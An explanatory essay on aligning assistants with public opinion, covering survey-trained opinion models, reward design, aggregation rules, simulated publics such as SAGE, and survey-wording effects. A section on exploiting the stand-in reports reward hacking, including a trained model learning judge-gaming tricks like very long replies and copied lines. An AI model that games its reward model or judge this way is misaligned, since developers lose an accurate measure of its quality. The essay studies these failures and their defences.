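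They had a language model rewrite Pew questions as user chat messages, then write replies that each argued for one of the survey's answers. For each group, they marked a reply arguing for the group's most common answer as better than a reply arguing for any other answer. They trained the assistant on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the assistant directly from the pairs, without a separate reward model.

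Another model had first removed every reply that refused or hedged, so the data could not show that a group preferred a balanced reply, even if all its members did. The pairs also treat an answer chosen by 45% of a group as simply worse than one chosen by 50%.

Training taught the models something about the groups. On new questions where groups' most common answers differed, the models picked their own group's answer 29% of the time before training and 41% afterwards. They picked another group's answer 28% of the time, so they had not just moved towards generally popular answers. But groups did not benefit equally from the same amount of training. The models matched Democrats better than Republicans from the start, and training roughly doubled the gap.

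Training on opinions also affected the models' personal advice. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues showed the models posts from a Reddit forum whose users had judged the author to be in the wrong. Models trained on Republicans' answers became less affirming towards these authors. Those trained on Democrats' answers became more affirming in three of the four base models, although the posts gave little or no clue to the author's politics. This may be because a model that learns a group's view of, say, family duties also applies it to family quarrels. Few survey respondents would expect their answers to be used this way.

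A developer could check how well people's opinions predict their ratings of replies before relying on that link. It could ask a few hundred people for their opinion on an issue and have them rate several replies about it. If most people prefer balanced replies whatever their opinion, rewarding the assistant for agreeing with their opinions would make it worse for them.

### Why rewarding popular answers removes the others

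Even if people did want replies that agreed with them, using opinion shares as rewards would not produce an assistant that reflects the public. In the car-free streets example, replies favouring broad expansion, exemptions and current access would earn rewards equal to their public support: 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. An assistant that favours the options with probabilities q₁, q₂ and q₃ has an expected reward of

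0.5q₁ + 0.3q₂ + 0.2q₃

An assistant that gives each answer as often as the public does has an expected reward of 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38, while one that always favours broad expansion gets 0.5. No other mixture can do better, because the expected reward is an average of the three rewards and so cannot exceed the largest. Training therefore pushes the assistant to give the same answer every time, although half the residents disagree with it.

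A more accurate stand-in would not help, since the rewards in this example are exactly right. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) prove the general result in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* and note that it holds even for a 51–49 split.

The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, whose strength is β, softens the effect but does not remove it. Under the rule that Slocum and colleagues give for a fully optimized assistant, the probability of answer y is proportional to

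π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

Here π₀(y) is the answer's probability before training and r(y) is its reward. If all three answers start out equally likely and β is 0.1, the trained assistant favours broad expansion 84% of the time, exemptions 11% and current access 4%. No single value of β reproduces all three shares, because the right ratio between the first two options requires a β of about 0.39, while the right ratio between the last two requires about 0.25.

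The solution is to change the objective. Suppose the reward is the logarithm of the public's share, p(y), and the assistant also earns a bonus for variety, equal to minus the logarithm of its own probability of giving that answer. The expected total is

Σ q(y) × [ln p(y) − ln q(y)]

An assistant that always favours broad expansion now scores ln 0.5, or −0.69, and one that matches the public scores 0. Every other mixture scores below 0, because the formula is minus the KL divergence of the public's shares from the assistant's. Xiao and colleagues showed that only a bonus of essentially this form guarantees a match with the preferences in the reward model. In practice, the bonus reduced the divergence but did not eliminate it. For a Llama 2 model, the divergence was 1.57, compared with 2.23 after standard training.

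In *No Preference Left Behind*, Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) tested a different distribution-matching loss on conversational replies. They used national survey results and had GPT-3.5 write replies that expressed each answer. Their model first states an opinion and then writes a reply that supports it. One part of the loss compares the probabilities of the stated opinions with the survey, and another trains the model to prefer replies that fit the stated opinion. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon distance between the stated opinions and the survey for a 2.8-billion-parameter model, where 0 is a perfect match.

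| | Imitating sample replies | DPO | Distribution-matching loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 |
| Pakistan | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 |
| South Africa | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 |

DPO started from the model in the first column and made it much worse, even though the preferred replies in its training data had the same mix of opinions as the population. With the new loss, only 58% of the replies for the United States expressed the opinion the model had just stated, according to GPT-4o. The replies may therefore have matched the public less well than the table suggests, though a larger model would probably be more consistent.

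Reinforcement learning can also train a model to match a distribution if the reward depends on how often the model has been giving an answer, as in the method of Ma and colleagues. *Sample What You Say* (2026) changes only the reward in a standard algorithm to train a model to draw its answers from a distribution described in the prompt. A developer could put the opinion model's prediction in that prompt, so that the assistant could follow new predictions without being retrained.

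All this matters only if each reply takes a side. A developer who wants every reply to cover a range of views could instead reward each one by the total share of people whose views it includes. A reply that covers broad expansion and exemptions would earn 0.8, and one that covers all three options would earn 1. The assistant could then give the same kind of reply every time without leaving anyone out. But one grudging sentence about current access would earn as much as a fair account of it.

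### Averages, the worst-off group and proportional shares

When the stand-in predicts how each group would react to a reply, the developer also has to decide how to combine the groups. Suppose it predicts the following approval for replies that favour each option, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Group | Share of residents | Broad expansion | Exemptions | Current access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants broad expansion | 50% | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
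| Wants exemptions | 30% | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Wants current access | 20% | 0.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Average | | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.29 |
| Lowest group | | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |

If the developer maximizes average approval, the assistant always favours broad expansion, and a fifth of residents never get a reply they approve of. Weighting raters by sortition, as Sana and colleagues did, corrects the group shares in this calculation, but the result is still an average. If the developer maximizes the approval of the worst-off group, the assistant always favours exemptions. This lowers average approval by only 0.02 and raises the lowest group's approval from 0 to 0.6.

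Under a proportional rule, the assistant favours the options 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. The three groups' approval is then 0.68, 0.76 and 0.38, averaging 0.64. Favouring exemptions every time would be better both on average and for the worst-off group, because the proportional rule depends only on first choices, not on how acceptable the compromise is.

On these numbers the worst-off rule looks best, but it depends on figures that are hard to get. An opinion survey might show that 20% of residents want current access, but it won't normally show that they would rate a reply about exemptions at 0.6, or that their 0.6 means the same as another group's. The worst-off rule is also sensitive to errors about whichever group scores lowest, which may be a small group that surveys measure badly.

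Averaging is also sensitive to small errors. The top two options in the table are 0.02 apart, so a small error by the stand-in could switch all of the assistant's replies from one to the other. Under the proportional rule, an error of 0.02 in a group's share changes the mix of replies by only 0.02. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make this argument about near-ties in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* and propose a training method based on axioms of proportional representation.

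They also point out that comparisons between replies don't reveal how many people rank each option first, which a proportional rule needs. Imagine a city where half the residents rank broad expansion first, exemptions second and current access last, and the other half rank them in reverse. Every comparison between two options splits 50–50, and nobody's first choice is exemptions. In another city, half the residents rank exemptions first, broad expansion second and current access last, and the other half rank them in reverse. Every comparison again splits 50–50, but half the city's first choice is exemptions. Asking residents for their preferred option would distinguish the two cities, which is an advantage of survey data over ordinary raters' comparisons, however many comparisons a developer collects.

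### Where to spend human labels

A developer can use both a stand-in and real people. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, studied how to use a limited number of human labels when a simulator supplies the rest. Each label records which of two replies a particular person prefers.

One method looks for comparisons that the simulator has probably got wrong. It asks three larger language models the same question and uses their average as an estimate of the true probability. If the simulator gives reply A a 90% chance of being preferred and the other models average 50%, the expected squared error is 0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.9² = 0.41. If the other models also average 90%, the expected error is 0.09, and the developer should use the human label on a different comparison.

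The method can also prioritize people in a chosen group, or people whose preferences the simulator currently predicts badly. One setting controls how much priority the badly predicted people get. At one end the method maximizes the average quality of the labels, and towards the other end it concentrates on the people whose preferences the simulator predicts worst.

The main result comes from comparing models trained with DPO on different mixtures of simulated and real labels. Models trained only on real labels predicted people's preferences better than models trained only on simulated labels. Models trained with real labels for 20% of the comparisons, chosen by this method, achieved 75% to 86% of that improvement. With two rival ways of choosing the same number of labels, models achieved 50% to 59% and 40% to 49%.

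These percentages make the effect sound larger than it was. The advantage over the better rival was 0.3 to 0.5 points on a 100-point accuracy scale, which suggests the whole gap between simulated and real labels was only one or two points. The "real" labels were also synthetic, taken from a dataset of invented people with invented preferences. Ding and colleagues used OpinionQA, which has real respondents, only to test the choice of labels, not to train an assistant.

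Thirteen people ranked a sample of replies by how well the replies suited the invented people. On average, they ranked replies from the model with 20% real labels about the same as those from the model with all real labels, and clearly above those from a model with randomly picked labels. The model with all real labels still came first more often, 38% of the time against 27%.

Changing which groups got priority affected the trained models' accuracy less than choosing informative comparisons did. In the two regions tested, it moved each measure of accuracy by at most 0.13 points, even though it could greatly change how the labels were distributed. For example, when the method otherwise maximized the average, doubling the weight of a group that made up a tenth of the people sent more than a third of the labels to that group.

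For an opinion model, the sensible way to do this is to poll people on questions where its predictions differ from those of other good models. This method would miss errors that the models share, like those Bang and colleagues found, because the models would agree on those questions and people wouldn't be polled on them. A developer should probably reserve some of its human labels for comparisons picked at random.

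### Could the assistant exploit the stand-in's errors?

An opinion model's errors are more dangerous in training than in evaluation, because training favors replies with high scores, including those that score high by mistake. Suppose an assistant writes 100 replies that each have 50% real approval, and the model's errors are random with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The reply with the highest score will have a predicted approval of about 75%. A developer who kept that reply would think approval had risen by 25 points when it had not changed.

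Random errors like these waste effort but don't make replies worse, and neither does a constant error. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) explains that if a stand-in overrates every reply by the same amount, the best reply still gets the highest score. The same error would ruin an estimate of the assistant's overall popularity, however. Replies get worse when errors correlate with something the assistant can easily produce more of, such as length or flattery.

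The best-known evidence is a 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarizes. They used one reward model as the ground truth and trained others to imitate it. As they optimized a language model against an imitation, its score from the ground-truth model rose at first and then fell.

How much an assistant can exploit an opinion model's errors depends on what the assistant controls. If it only picks from a survey's answers, the damage is limited. When no predicted share is off by more than 0.10, the answer with the highest predicted share has a real share at most 0.20 below that of the most popular answer. Free-text replies leave far more room for exploitation, because another model usually has to judge which opinion a reply expresses or how much a group would like it, and the assistant can learn wording that this second model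 misjudges. This judging step, rather than the opinion model, may therefore be the weakest point.

No well-known study has trained an assistant against a survey-trained opinion model and then checked the result with real people, but evidence from other simulated humans is not reassuring. *LOGIGEN* (2026) trained agents to carry out tasks for a simulated user, played by a language model that behaved nearly the same way each time. The agents kept scoring well with that user, but when a different model played the user, their performance rose and then fell as training went on. Making the simulated user more varied reduced the problem.

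Model judges have similar weaknesses. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), researchers trained a model to write realistic dialogue, with a small language model as the judge. The trained model learned to write very long replies, repeat recent lines word for word and put several alternative replies in brackets. Filters and a reward based on length stopped some of these tricks but led to new ones. The tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge that the researchers had found too expensive to train with. *OdysSim* (2026) also reports tricks aimed at the judge and adds a second model that detects and penalizes them.

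Researchers have proposed several defences. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) recommends training the simulator to behave more like real users before training anything against it, which is roughly what survey training does for opinions. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proposes building the reward model against an adversary that searches for its largest exploitable error. Retraining a reward model on fresh human feedback also slows the decline, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), but each round helps less than the last.

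Whichever defence a developer uses, they can't use the stand-in that trained the assistant to judge whether training worked, because the assistant has just learned to score well with it. The developer needs a representative sample of people to rate replies the assistant wrote after training. Ratings collected beforehand would only show how wrong the stand-in was about the old replies, before training could teach the assistant to exploit its mistakes.

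## Consulting a simulated public when the assistant answers

A developer can have the assistant consult a stand-in each time a user asks a contested question, instead of retraining it. The developer can then update the stand-in without changing the assistant, and can even use another company's assistant. Because the assistant never trains against the stand-in, it cannot learn to exploit the stand-in's errors. However, every contested question requires extra computation, and the user waits longer for an answer.

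### Modular Pluralism

Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Pluralism*, built an early system of this kind. They trained copies of a small Mistral model on six collections of mostly American writing from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news and social media. When a user asks a question, each of these community models comments on it. A larger model, such as ChatGPT, then uses the comments to answer.

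The assistant uses the six comments differently for each type of pluralism. For Overton pluralism, it summarises them all in one reply. For steerable pluralism, it picks the comment that best fits the perspective the user asked for and bases its reply on that. For distributional pluralism, it reads each comment separately and gives a probability to each possible answer. It then averages these probabilities, weighting each community by its share of the population, such as the proportion of voters who are registered Democrats.

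Human judges found the system's replies more pluralistic than those of ChatGPT with an instruction to reflect diverse perspectives, which tended to follow a rigid "on one hand, on the other" template. But on a dataset that lists the values at stake in various situations, ChatGPT's replies still reflected only 29% of the values with the six community models, and 38% after Feng and colleagues added models trained on descriptions of cultures from different continents.

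On average, the final summarised reply reflected only 51% of the community models' comments, and 34% of its sentences contained material that no community model had supplied. A user could not tell which sentences these were.

The system also brought answers closer to international survey results. For ChatGPT, the average Jensen–Shannon distance fell from 0.435 to 0.316. The gains were largest for the United States and smallest for Nigeria, as expected from the training text. A developer can add a community model to fill such a gap. One for African culture reduced the distance for Nigeria and Kenya by an average of 6.7%.

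When Suh and colleagues tested Modular Pluralism against US surveys, its predicted shares were further from the real ones than a uniform guess. Yet it was better than prompting at identifying the most popular answer, with an error rate of 55.6% on OpinionQA, compared with 72.7%. To see how both can be true, suppose that three communities each split 50–30–20 between broad expansion of the car-free streets, exemptions and current access. Each community model writes a comment supporting its community's most common view, broad expansion. The larger model reads each comment and puts nearly all its probability on that answer. Whatever weights the developer chooses, the average is then close to 100% for broad expansion rather than 50%, because the disagreement within each community was lost before the averaging.

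Weighting readers of left-leaning news by the number of registered Democrats does not produce a representative sample, because the two groups are not the same people.

### Simulation-augmented generation

In *For Questions of Ought, AI Could Use Some SAGE Advice*, Milli, Berker and colleagues (2026) propose replacing fixed communities with simulated individuals. Their method, simulation-augmented generation (SAGE), is meant for questions about what people ought to do or think.

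Suppose a user asks whether their country should have mandatory military service. The assistant chooses a reference population, such as the country's adults, which the user may be able to change. It selects some simulated members of that population and asks each an open question about what matters most. One might stress being ready to defend the country, and another what young people would have to give up. The assistant combines their answers into a single reply and tells the user whom it consulted and how representative the reply is.

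The choice of population can determine the result. For a question about car-free streets, the assistant could consult the people who live in the city centre, everyone in the city, or everyone who travels into it. Only the last group would include drivers from the suburbs. Letting the user change the population makes this choice visible, but many users will keep the default, and others may pick whichever population agrees with them.

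Combining the answers is the least developed step. Modular Pluralism showed how much a summary can drop or add, and a related experiment suggests that some people's views may count for more than they should. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) built agents that each interview one person and then represent that person in a group discussion. Another model drafts the group's policy. In 5,947 discussions, agents representing simulated people divided a budget among four priorities. The final budget was closer to a person's wishes if their agent wrote longer messages, cooperated less or spoke later. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence, and those running on Mistral Large had the least.

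These advantages are unrelated to how many people hold a view. A developer using SAGE could reduce them by limiting all simulated replies to the same length, shuffling their order and using one model for everybody.

An honest disclosure would say that the residents were simulated, name the population, and report how closely the simulation has matched real people on similar questions. Saying only that "ten residents were consulted" would be false. Disclosure informs the user but does not give the people being simulated a say, and *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) argues that nobody should simulate a population without its participation.

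### Does it leave the user free to decide?

Milli and colleagues base their case on user agency. They argue that when a question about what to do or think has no established right answer, the main danger is that the assistant steers users towards a conclusion instead of helping them reach their own. An assistant that shows what other people think, and why, is supposed to mirror society and leave the judgment to the user.

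The danger seems real, since *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports the effect in its title. If advice sways people even without reasons, adding reasons to a single recommendation may not protect their independence.

But reflecting public opinion can also steer people. A user who learns that most of their neighbours want broad expansion may go along with them. And many practical questions have better and worse answers whatever the public thinks. Someone who asks whether they can leave a confused elderly parent alone for the weekend needs advice about the risks, not a range of opinions. Even the car-free streets question has factual parts, such as the effect on traffic, for which the assistant should look for measurements instead of asking simulated residents. SAGE therefore depends on first deciding which questions, or parts of questions, are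 matters of opinion.

In a study by Anthis and colleagues, 746 people tried three ways of setting a budget for AI safety. They preferred having an agent represent them in a discussion to having a single AI interview them and write the policy alone. Most liked taking part in the discussion themselves best, although the agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. This supports SAGE only in part, because each agent had interviewed the participant it represented, whereas a SAGE user would read the simulated views of strangers. A more direct test would measure how much users' opinions change after different kinds of reply, and how well users can explain the view they reject.

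### Choosing ten people out of a thousand

Simulating 1,000 people for every question would be slow and expensive, and their replies would take up much of the text an assistant can read at once. Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation*, studied how to consult only a few of these simulated people and still represent the rest.

Their condition adapts an idea from the theory of elections. If there are n simulated people and k places, a group S is large enough to claim ℓ places when

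|S| ≥ ℓn/k

With 1,000 people and 10 places, a group of 100 can claim one place and a group of 300 can claim three. The group also has to be cohesive, meaning that its members hold similar views. To measure this, Kraiczy and colleagues use a model that turns each reply into a point in space, with replies that express similar opinions close together. For every group S that is large enough to claim ℓ places, and every reply c that was not selected, at least ℓ of the selected replies x must satisfy

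min Δ(v_i, x) ≤ max Δ(v_i, c)

Here Δ is distance, v_i is the point for person i's view, and both the minimum and the maximum are over the members of S. The left-hand side is the distance from x to the nearest member of S, and the right-hand side is the distance from c to the furthest member.

Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 residents care mainly about access for disabled drivers, and that one unselected reply is within 0.2 of each of their views. The condition then guarantees that at least one selected reply is within 0.2 of at least one of these residents. By the triangle inequality, that reply could be up to 0.6 away from some of the other 99. The guarantee is weaker still for a group of 100 people with scattered opinions, because any single reply is far from some of them.

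An algorithm that satisfies the condition gives each person one unit of voting weight and grows a circle around every candidate reply at the same rate. As soon as the people inside a circle have 100 units left between them, the algorithm gives that reply a place and deducts 100 units from those people. It continues until all ten places are full. A cohesive group of 300 can fill three places before its units run out, and the same limit prevents a majority from taking every place.

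K-means, a standard method for grouping data, does not guarantee this. Suppose there are three places to represent six residents, four of whom have identical views while the other two each have a view of their own. K-means gives each view one place, although the four who agree make up two-thirds of the residents and so have a claim to two.

As described so far, the algorithm still needs a reply from everyone before it can choose. Kraiczy and colleagues avoid this by training a smaller model to predict where each person's reply would fall, based on a summary of that person or their opinions. The algorithm chooses ten people from the predictions, and only those ten write replies. They proved that the guarantee then weakens with the size of two errors. Measuring distances as angles, if a group's members are all within β of an unselected reply, the required number of selected replies must be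 within

β + 2α + 4η

of some member of the group. Here η is the largest error in predicting where a simulated reply will fall, and α is the largest gap between a real person's view and their simulation's reply. If α is large, the promise to real people means little, however well the selection works.

They also calculated how many people a developer needs to simulate. For a random sample from a population of n_H people, a sufficient number is

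n = ln(2k·n_H/δ) / (2ε²)

where δ is the accepted chance of failure and ε is the extra share of the population a group needs before the guarantee covers it. With ten places, a 5% chance of failure and an ε of 0.04, this gives about 7,900 simulations for a country of 260 million adults and about 9,000 for a world of 8 billion people. Kraiczy and colleagues give the figure of 9,000 for an ε of 0.03, but their formula gives 16,000 in that case.

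For the same country, 1,000 simulations correspond to an ε of about 0.11. The formula then guarantees a place only to cohesive groups that make up at least about 21% of the real population, rather than 10%, and the selected replies may also be further from the group's views. This is the worst case, and the algorithm may do much better in practice. Still, the guarantee that a cohesive group of 100 gets one of the ten places applies to the simulated thousand and does not automatically extend to the same share of the public.

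### What the experiments tested

Kraiczy and colleagues tested the method on two sets of simulated people. The first was based on 310 Americans who had discussed the 2024 campus protests on Remesh, a platform where participants write opinions and vote on each other's. They were recruited to resemble the US population. A small Llama model received each person's demographic profile, comments and votes, and answered new questions as that person. The second set imitated 4,567 users of the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong.

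For every number of places from three to ten, the new method met the proportionality condition on more questions than k-means or random selection. All three did worse as the number of places rose, probably because more places entitle smaller groups to one, and small errors in the predicted positions can hide a small group.

One question was whether pension fund managers should be allowed to consider ethical or political factors, even at a slight cost to returns. About 80% of the simulated people said yes. A group needed 25% of the people to be entitled to one of the four places, so the opponents were too few to be entitled to any. The method picked four replies in favour, all with nearly the same proviso about protecting the fund's finances. K-means and random selection both included opponents but under-represented the main group of supporters, so they failed the condition.

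That is an odd success for a system meant to show users the range of opinion, because the assistant would have had nothing to summarise from the fifth of the population who disagreed. Dividing the four seats proportionally, rounded to whole numbers, would have given supporters three and opponents one. With ten seats, a cohesive fifth would have a claim to two, but the method was less reliable with more seats. The method did better on whether students should be allowed to set up protest encampments, where it picked two opponents, one supporter and one person who saw a grey area, while k-means picked four opponents.

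Kraiczy and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limit of their experiments. They had no record of what the real people thought about the new questions, so they treated each simulated reply as that person's true view. The results therefore show how well ten simulated people represent the other simulated people, not how well they represent Americans or Reddit users.

The Reddit data suggest that this difference is large. When a real user had judged someone to be in the wrong and the simulated user also gave a verdict, the simulated verdict was the opposite 87% of the time. If critics are missing from the pool, no method of selecting from it can represent them.

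### What a survey-trained model could supply

Simulated individuals can give reasons for opinions that a survey-trained opinion model reports only as percentages. Jang and colleagues argue that simulations should be tested separately for finding arguments and for estimating how many people hold them. Their personas produced varied arguments and responded to one another's points, even though the personas' opinions did not match the population's. A developer could therefore use simulated people to find arguments and an opinion model to estimate how common each position is.

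Suppose that 700 of 1,000 simulated residents want broad expansion, 200 want exemptions and 100 want current access, while the opinion model predicts shares of 50%, 30% and 20%. The developer could give the simulated residents different starting budgets:

| Position | Simulated people | Budget each | Total budget | Places out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad expansion | 700 | 0.71 | 500 | 5 |
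| Exemptions | 200 | 1.50 | 300 | 3 |
| Current access | 100 | 2.00 | 200 | 2 |

If each camp is cohesive, the places would split 7–2–1 with equal budgets and 5–3–2 with the new ones. The new budgets are survey weights applied to simulated people. Nobody appears to have tested them in this setting, and they would inherit the opinion model's errors. If the model's figure for current access could be off by 10 percentage points, the right number of places is anywhere from one to three.

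Reweighting cannot represent a view that nobody in the pool holds. Jang and colleagues, for example, found no supporters of higher parental-leave pay among their GPT-6-sol personas, so that view could not have been included under any budget. Comparing the pool with the opinion model's predictions could at least reveal such gaps. If the model predicts substantial support for an answer that no simulated person gives, the assistant should say that its range of views is incomplete or look for the missing arguments elsewhere.

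An opinion model cannot supply those arguments. It might predict that 20% of residents want to keep current access without showing whether they are worried about deliveries, disabled parking or the cost of the scheme. A simulated resident might also suggest a position that isn't listed, such as closing the streets only at weekends. The developer could then add it to the answer options and have the opinion model estimate support for it.

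The simulated reasons also need checking. *Justice After Identity* (2026) warns that a model playing a member of a group may reproduce the vocabulary, attitudes and moral arguments associated with that group without having lived that person's life. A simulated wheelchair user might speak fluently about inclusion but never mention that the library's only accessible entrance is on the street the city wants to close. Such answers may be good enough for a general account of the debate, but an assistant should not present them as testimony.

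### One opinion, percentages or several views

Suppose that the stand-in's prediction of a 50–30–20 split over the car-free streets is exactly right. The assistant could still use this information in very different ways:

| | What one user reads | What the stand-in must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Samples one view | An argument for broad expansion, or for exemptions, or for current access | Shares |
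| Reports percentages | A breakdown of 50%, 30% and 20% | Shares |
| Describes several views | The case for each of the three positions | Positions and reasons |

Sampling satisfies distributional pluralism, since the three opinions appear in the right proportions over a million chats. But each user reads only one opinion and cannot tell that another user, or the same user on another day, might have read a different one.

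The total variation distance between one reply and the public is 1 − p(y), where p(y) is the share who hold the opinion in the reply. With sampling, the average distance over all users is

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.62

An assistant that always argued for broad expansion would have a distance of 0.5 for every user. So individual users get a less representative picture, on average, from the assistant that matches the public perfectly than from one that repeats the most popular opinion.

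There is still an argument for sampling, because an assistant that talks to millions of people arguably should not push them all in the same direction. If one user in ten adopts whatever opinion the assistant gives, an assistant that always argues for broad expansion raises support from 50% to 55%. One that samples leaves support at 50%, because it persuades as many users to drop their support as to adopt it.

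But it still influences individual users. The chance that a sampled opinion differs from the user's own is also 0.62, so about 6% of all users would change their minds because of a random draw. A poll would not detect these changes, since the totals stay the same. Balanced totals are therefore the wrong thing to measure if the aim is to protect each person's ability to make up their own mind.

Reporting percentages removes the lottery, since everyone gets the same information. However, a user may mistake "50% of residents want broad expansion" for a poll result. The assistant should say that the figure is a prediction and round it to something like "about half" when the error is several points. It should also not imply that the most popular answer is right. *NORMCRAFT* (2026), which describes a system that generates cultural norms to guide an assistant's advice, warns against treating a common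 practice as an obligation and recommends letting users contest a norm or decline advice based on it.

Percentages also don't show why people disagree, which a user often needs to know in order to decide. A description of several views shows the reasons, and it comes closest to what Milli and colleagues want. Its main weakness is that it can misrepresent how common each view is. Three paragraphs of equal length make a position held by 20% of residents look as popular as one held by 50%.

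This affects whom the assistant should simulate. If the final reply describes each position once, five simulated people who favour broad expansion add no more positions than one would, although they may offer different reasons. The selection should above all give every position with enough support at least one place. A proportional method uses several places to show that a view is popular, but the summary may then omit that information. It may work better to select simulated people for the range of their positions and reasons, and to state each position's approximate share of support separately.

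In the pension example, the assistant would then explain the case for considering ethical factors and the case for looking only at returns, and say that about four in five people probably favour considering ethical factors. That estimate could come from an opinion model that the developer has checked against real polls on similar questions. Without such a check, the assistant could still describe both views and say it does not know how many people hold each.

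## Whether survey answers measure values

An opinion model that passes every check against real polls is accurate only about survey answers. A developer who uses it in alignment also has to assume that those answers reflect values people hold and would want an assistant to respect. Since the 1960s, survey researchers have questioned whether survey answers reflect such values.

### Answers that change between interviews

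In "The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics" (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse studied a panel of Americans who answered the same policy questions roughly every two years. On a typical question, only about 13 in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. Converse estimated that 18 in 20 members of Congress would take the same side both times.

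People's second answers predicted their third answers no better than their first answers did. If people had simply been changing their minds, the second answers should have been the better predictor. Converse concluded that a minority had firm views that never changed and that nearly everyone else answered at random. If so, 13 in 20 people giving consistent answers implies that about 30% had a settled view, since 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5 = 0.65. The theory fitted one question almost perfectly, on whether government or private business should handle things like housing and electric power, but fitted others less well. For that question, Converse put the settled group at under 20% of the electorate.

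Some answers were much steadier. Party loyalty barely changed, and opinions on school desegregation were more stable than opinions on foreign aid. People who had brought up a subject themselves earlier in the interview also answered questions about it fairly consistently. This suggests that the questions worked well enough for people who cared about the subject.

Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, found similar instability in interviews held six months apart in 1980. Only 45% to 55% of people gave the same answer both times, and about 30% would have done so by chance. The main reply to Converse, from Christopher Achen and others, is that people have stable attitudes but survey questions are vague, so the same attitude can lead to different answers on different days. Zaller and Feldman object that this "measurement error" makes up half or more of the variation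 in typical answers, and that nobody had explained where it comes from.

### Answers put together on the spot

Their own explanation is that most people have reasons, or "considerations", for favouring either side of an issue, and answer from whichever ones come to mind. They cite a man with plenty of opinions who could not decide whether the government should guarantee incomes because those opinions conflicted. He wanted more equality, but he was angry at people who claimed welfare and refused to work.

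A small calculation shows how much this could explain. Suppose that 60% of the thoughts a resident has about car-free streets favour expanding them, and that the resident goes with the majority of the first three that come to mind. The chance of a yes is

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.65

The chance that the resident gives the same answer in two interviews is then 0.65² + 0.35², or 54.5%. That is close to the 50% expected from coin flips, even though the resident has real views and leans clearly to one side.

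Now suppose the pollster has just asked about late deliveries, so that one of the three thoughts is certain to be against expansion. The resident will say yes only if the other two are both in favour, which has a 0.6², or 36%, chance. In a city of such residents, the previous question would reduce support from 65% to 36%.

The order of survey questions can change people's answers substantially. Zaller and Feldman describe a Cold War experiment in which 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters work in the United States. When interviewers first asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia, which most people favoured, 73% were willing. The earlier question presumably made people think about fairness. It is hard to say which figure reflects the public's real opinion, because the people who had thought about fairness arguably gave the better-considered answer.

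Zaller developed the theory in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, also published in 1992. Zaller (2012) still accepted the model but thought the book had overstated the importance of what people say in surveys.

If Converse is right, a developer should ignore most answers on obscure issues. If Achen is right, asking more and better questions will reveal what people think. If Zaller and Feldman are right, a survey percentage reflects the considerations on people's minds that day, and a different questionnaire could have brought out others that are just as real.

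### One policy, two majorities

The best-known wording experiment is in the General Social Survey, which asks whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on various things. Some respondents hear "welfare" and others hear "assistance to the poor". AP-NORC (2020), a polling centre run by the Associated Press and NORC, gives these results for 2014:

| | "Assistance to the poor" | "Welfare" |
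|---|---|---|
| Too little | 62% | 19% |
| About the right amount | 24% | 29% |
| Too much | 12% | 49% |

The gap persisted across years. *Wording Effects on the National Spending Priority Items across Time, 1984-2004* (Smith, 2006) compared the two wordings in 15 surveys, with about 29,300 respondents randomly assigned to one or the other. On average, "welfare" got 43.7 percentage points fewer "too little" answers, and the gap was never smaller than 38 points.

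Most subjects are less sensitive to wording. Of the 11 pairs of wordings that Smith examined, the next largest effect was 26.3 points, between "solving the problems of the big cities" and "assistance to big cities". The two largest effects account for more than two-thirds of the total difference. Changing "the military, armaments, and defense" to "national defense" made almost no difference, and neither did rewording the question on space exploration.

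The welfare result does not prove that people's opinions are shallow. The word "welfare" may bring to mind waste and undeserving recipients, as Zaller and Feldman's theory would suggest. But it also names particular government programmes, and someone can want to help the poor and dislike those programmes without contradiction. Both answers would then be meaningful, and it would be a mistake to treat either as the public's view on helping the poor.

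The answers in an experiment Donald Rugg published in 1941 are harder to defend. Among Americans with an opinion, 54% said the United States should forbid public speeches against democracy, while 75% said it should not allow them. Forbidding a speech and not allowing it are the same policy, but "forbid" sounds harsher.

The answer options also affect the results. In the 1980 interviews, people could say they hadn't thought about an issue. In January, about 9% had no view on relations with Russia and 17% had none on cutting government services. By June, roughly two-thirds of the people who had no view on services in January had picked a position on the scale, while others who had picked one in January now had none. Without this option, a survey will count many such people as supporters or opponents.

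Agreement bias also distorts survey answers. Suppose that one resident in ten agrees with any statement a pollster reads out and that the rest are evenly split on whether the city should expand its car-free streets. Then 55% will agree with the pollster's statement, whether it is for or against expansion.

### How these effects enter an opinion model

An opinion model learns how people answered a particular wording. It could correctly predict 19% for "welfare" and 62% for "assistance to the poor", but a developer who tried only one wording would not see the other result. On a subject like this, the developer's choice of words matters far more than the model's accuracy, because the two response distributions are 0.43 apart in total variation distance, seven to ten times the average error of Imam's European model.

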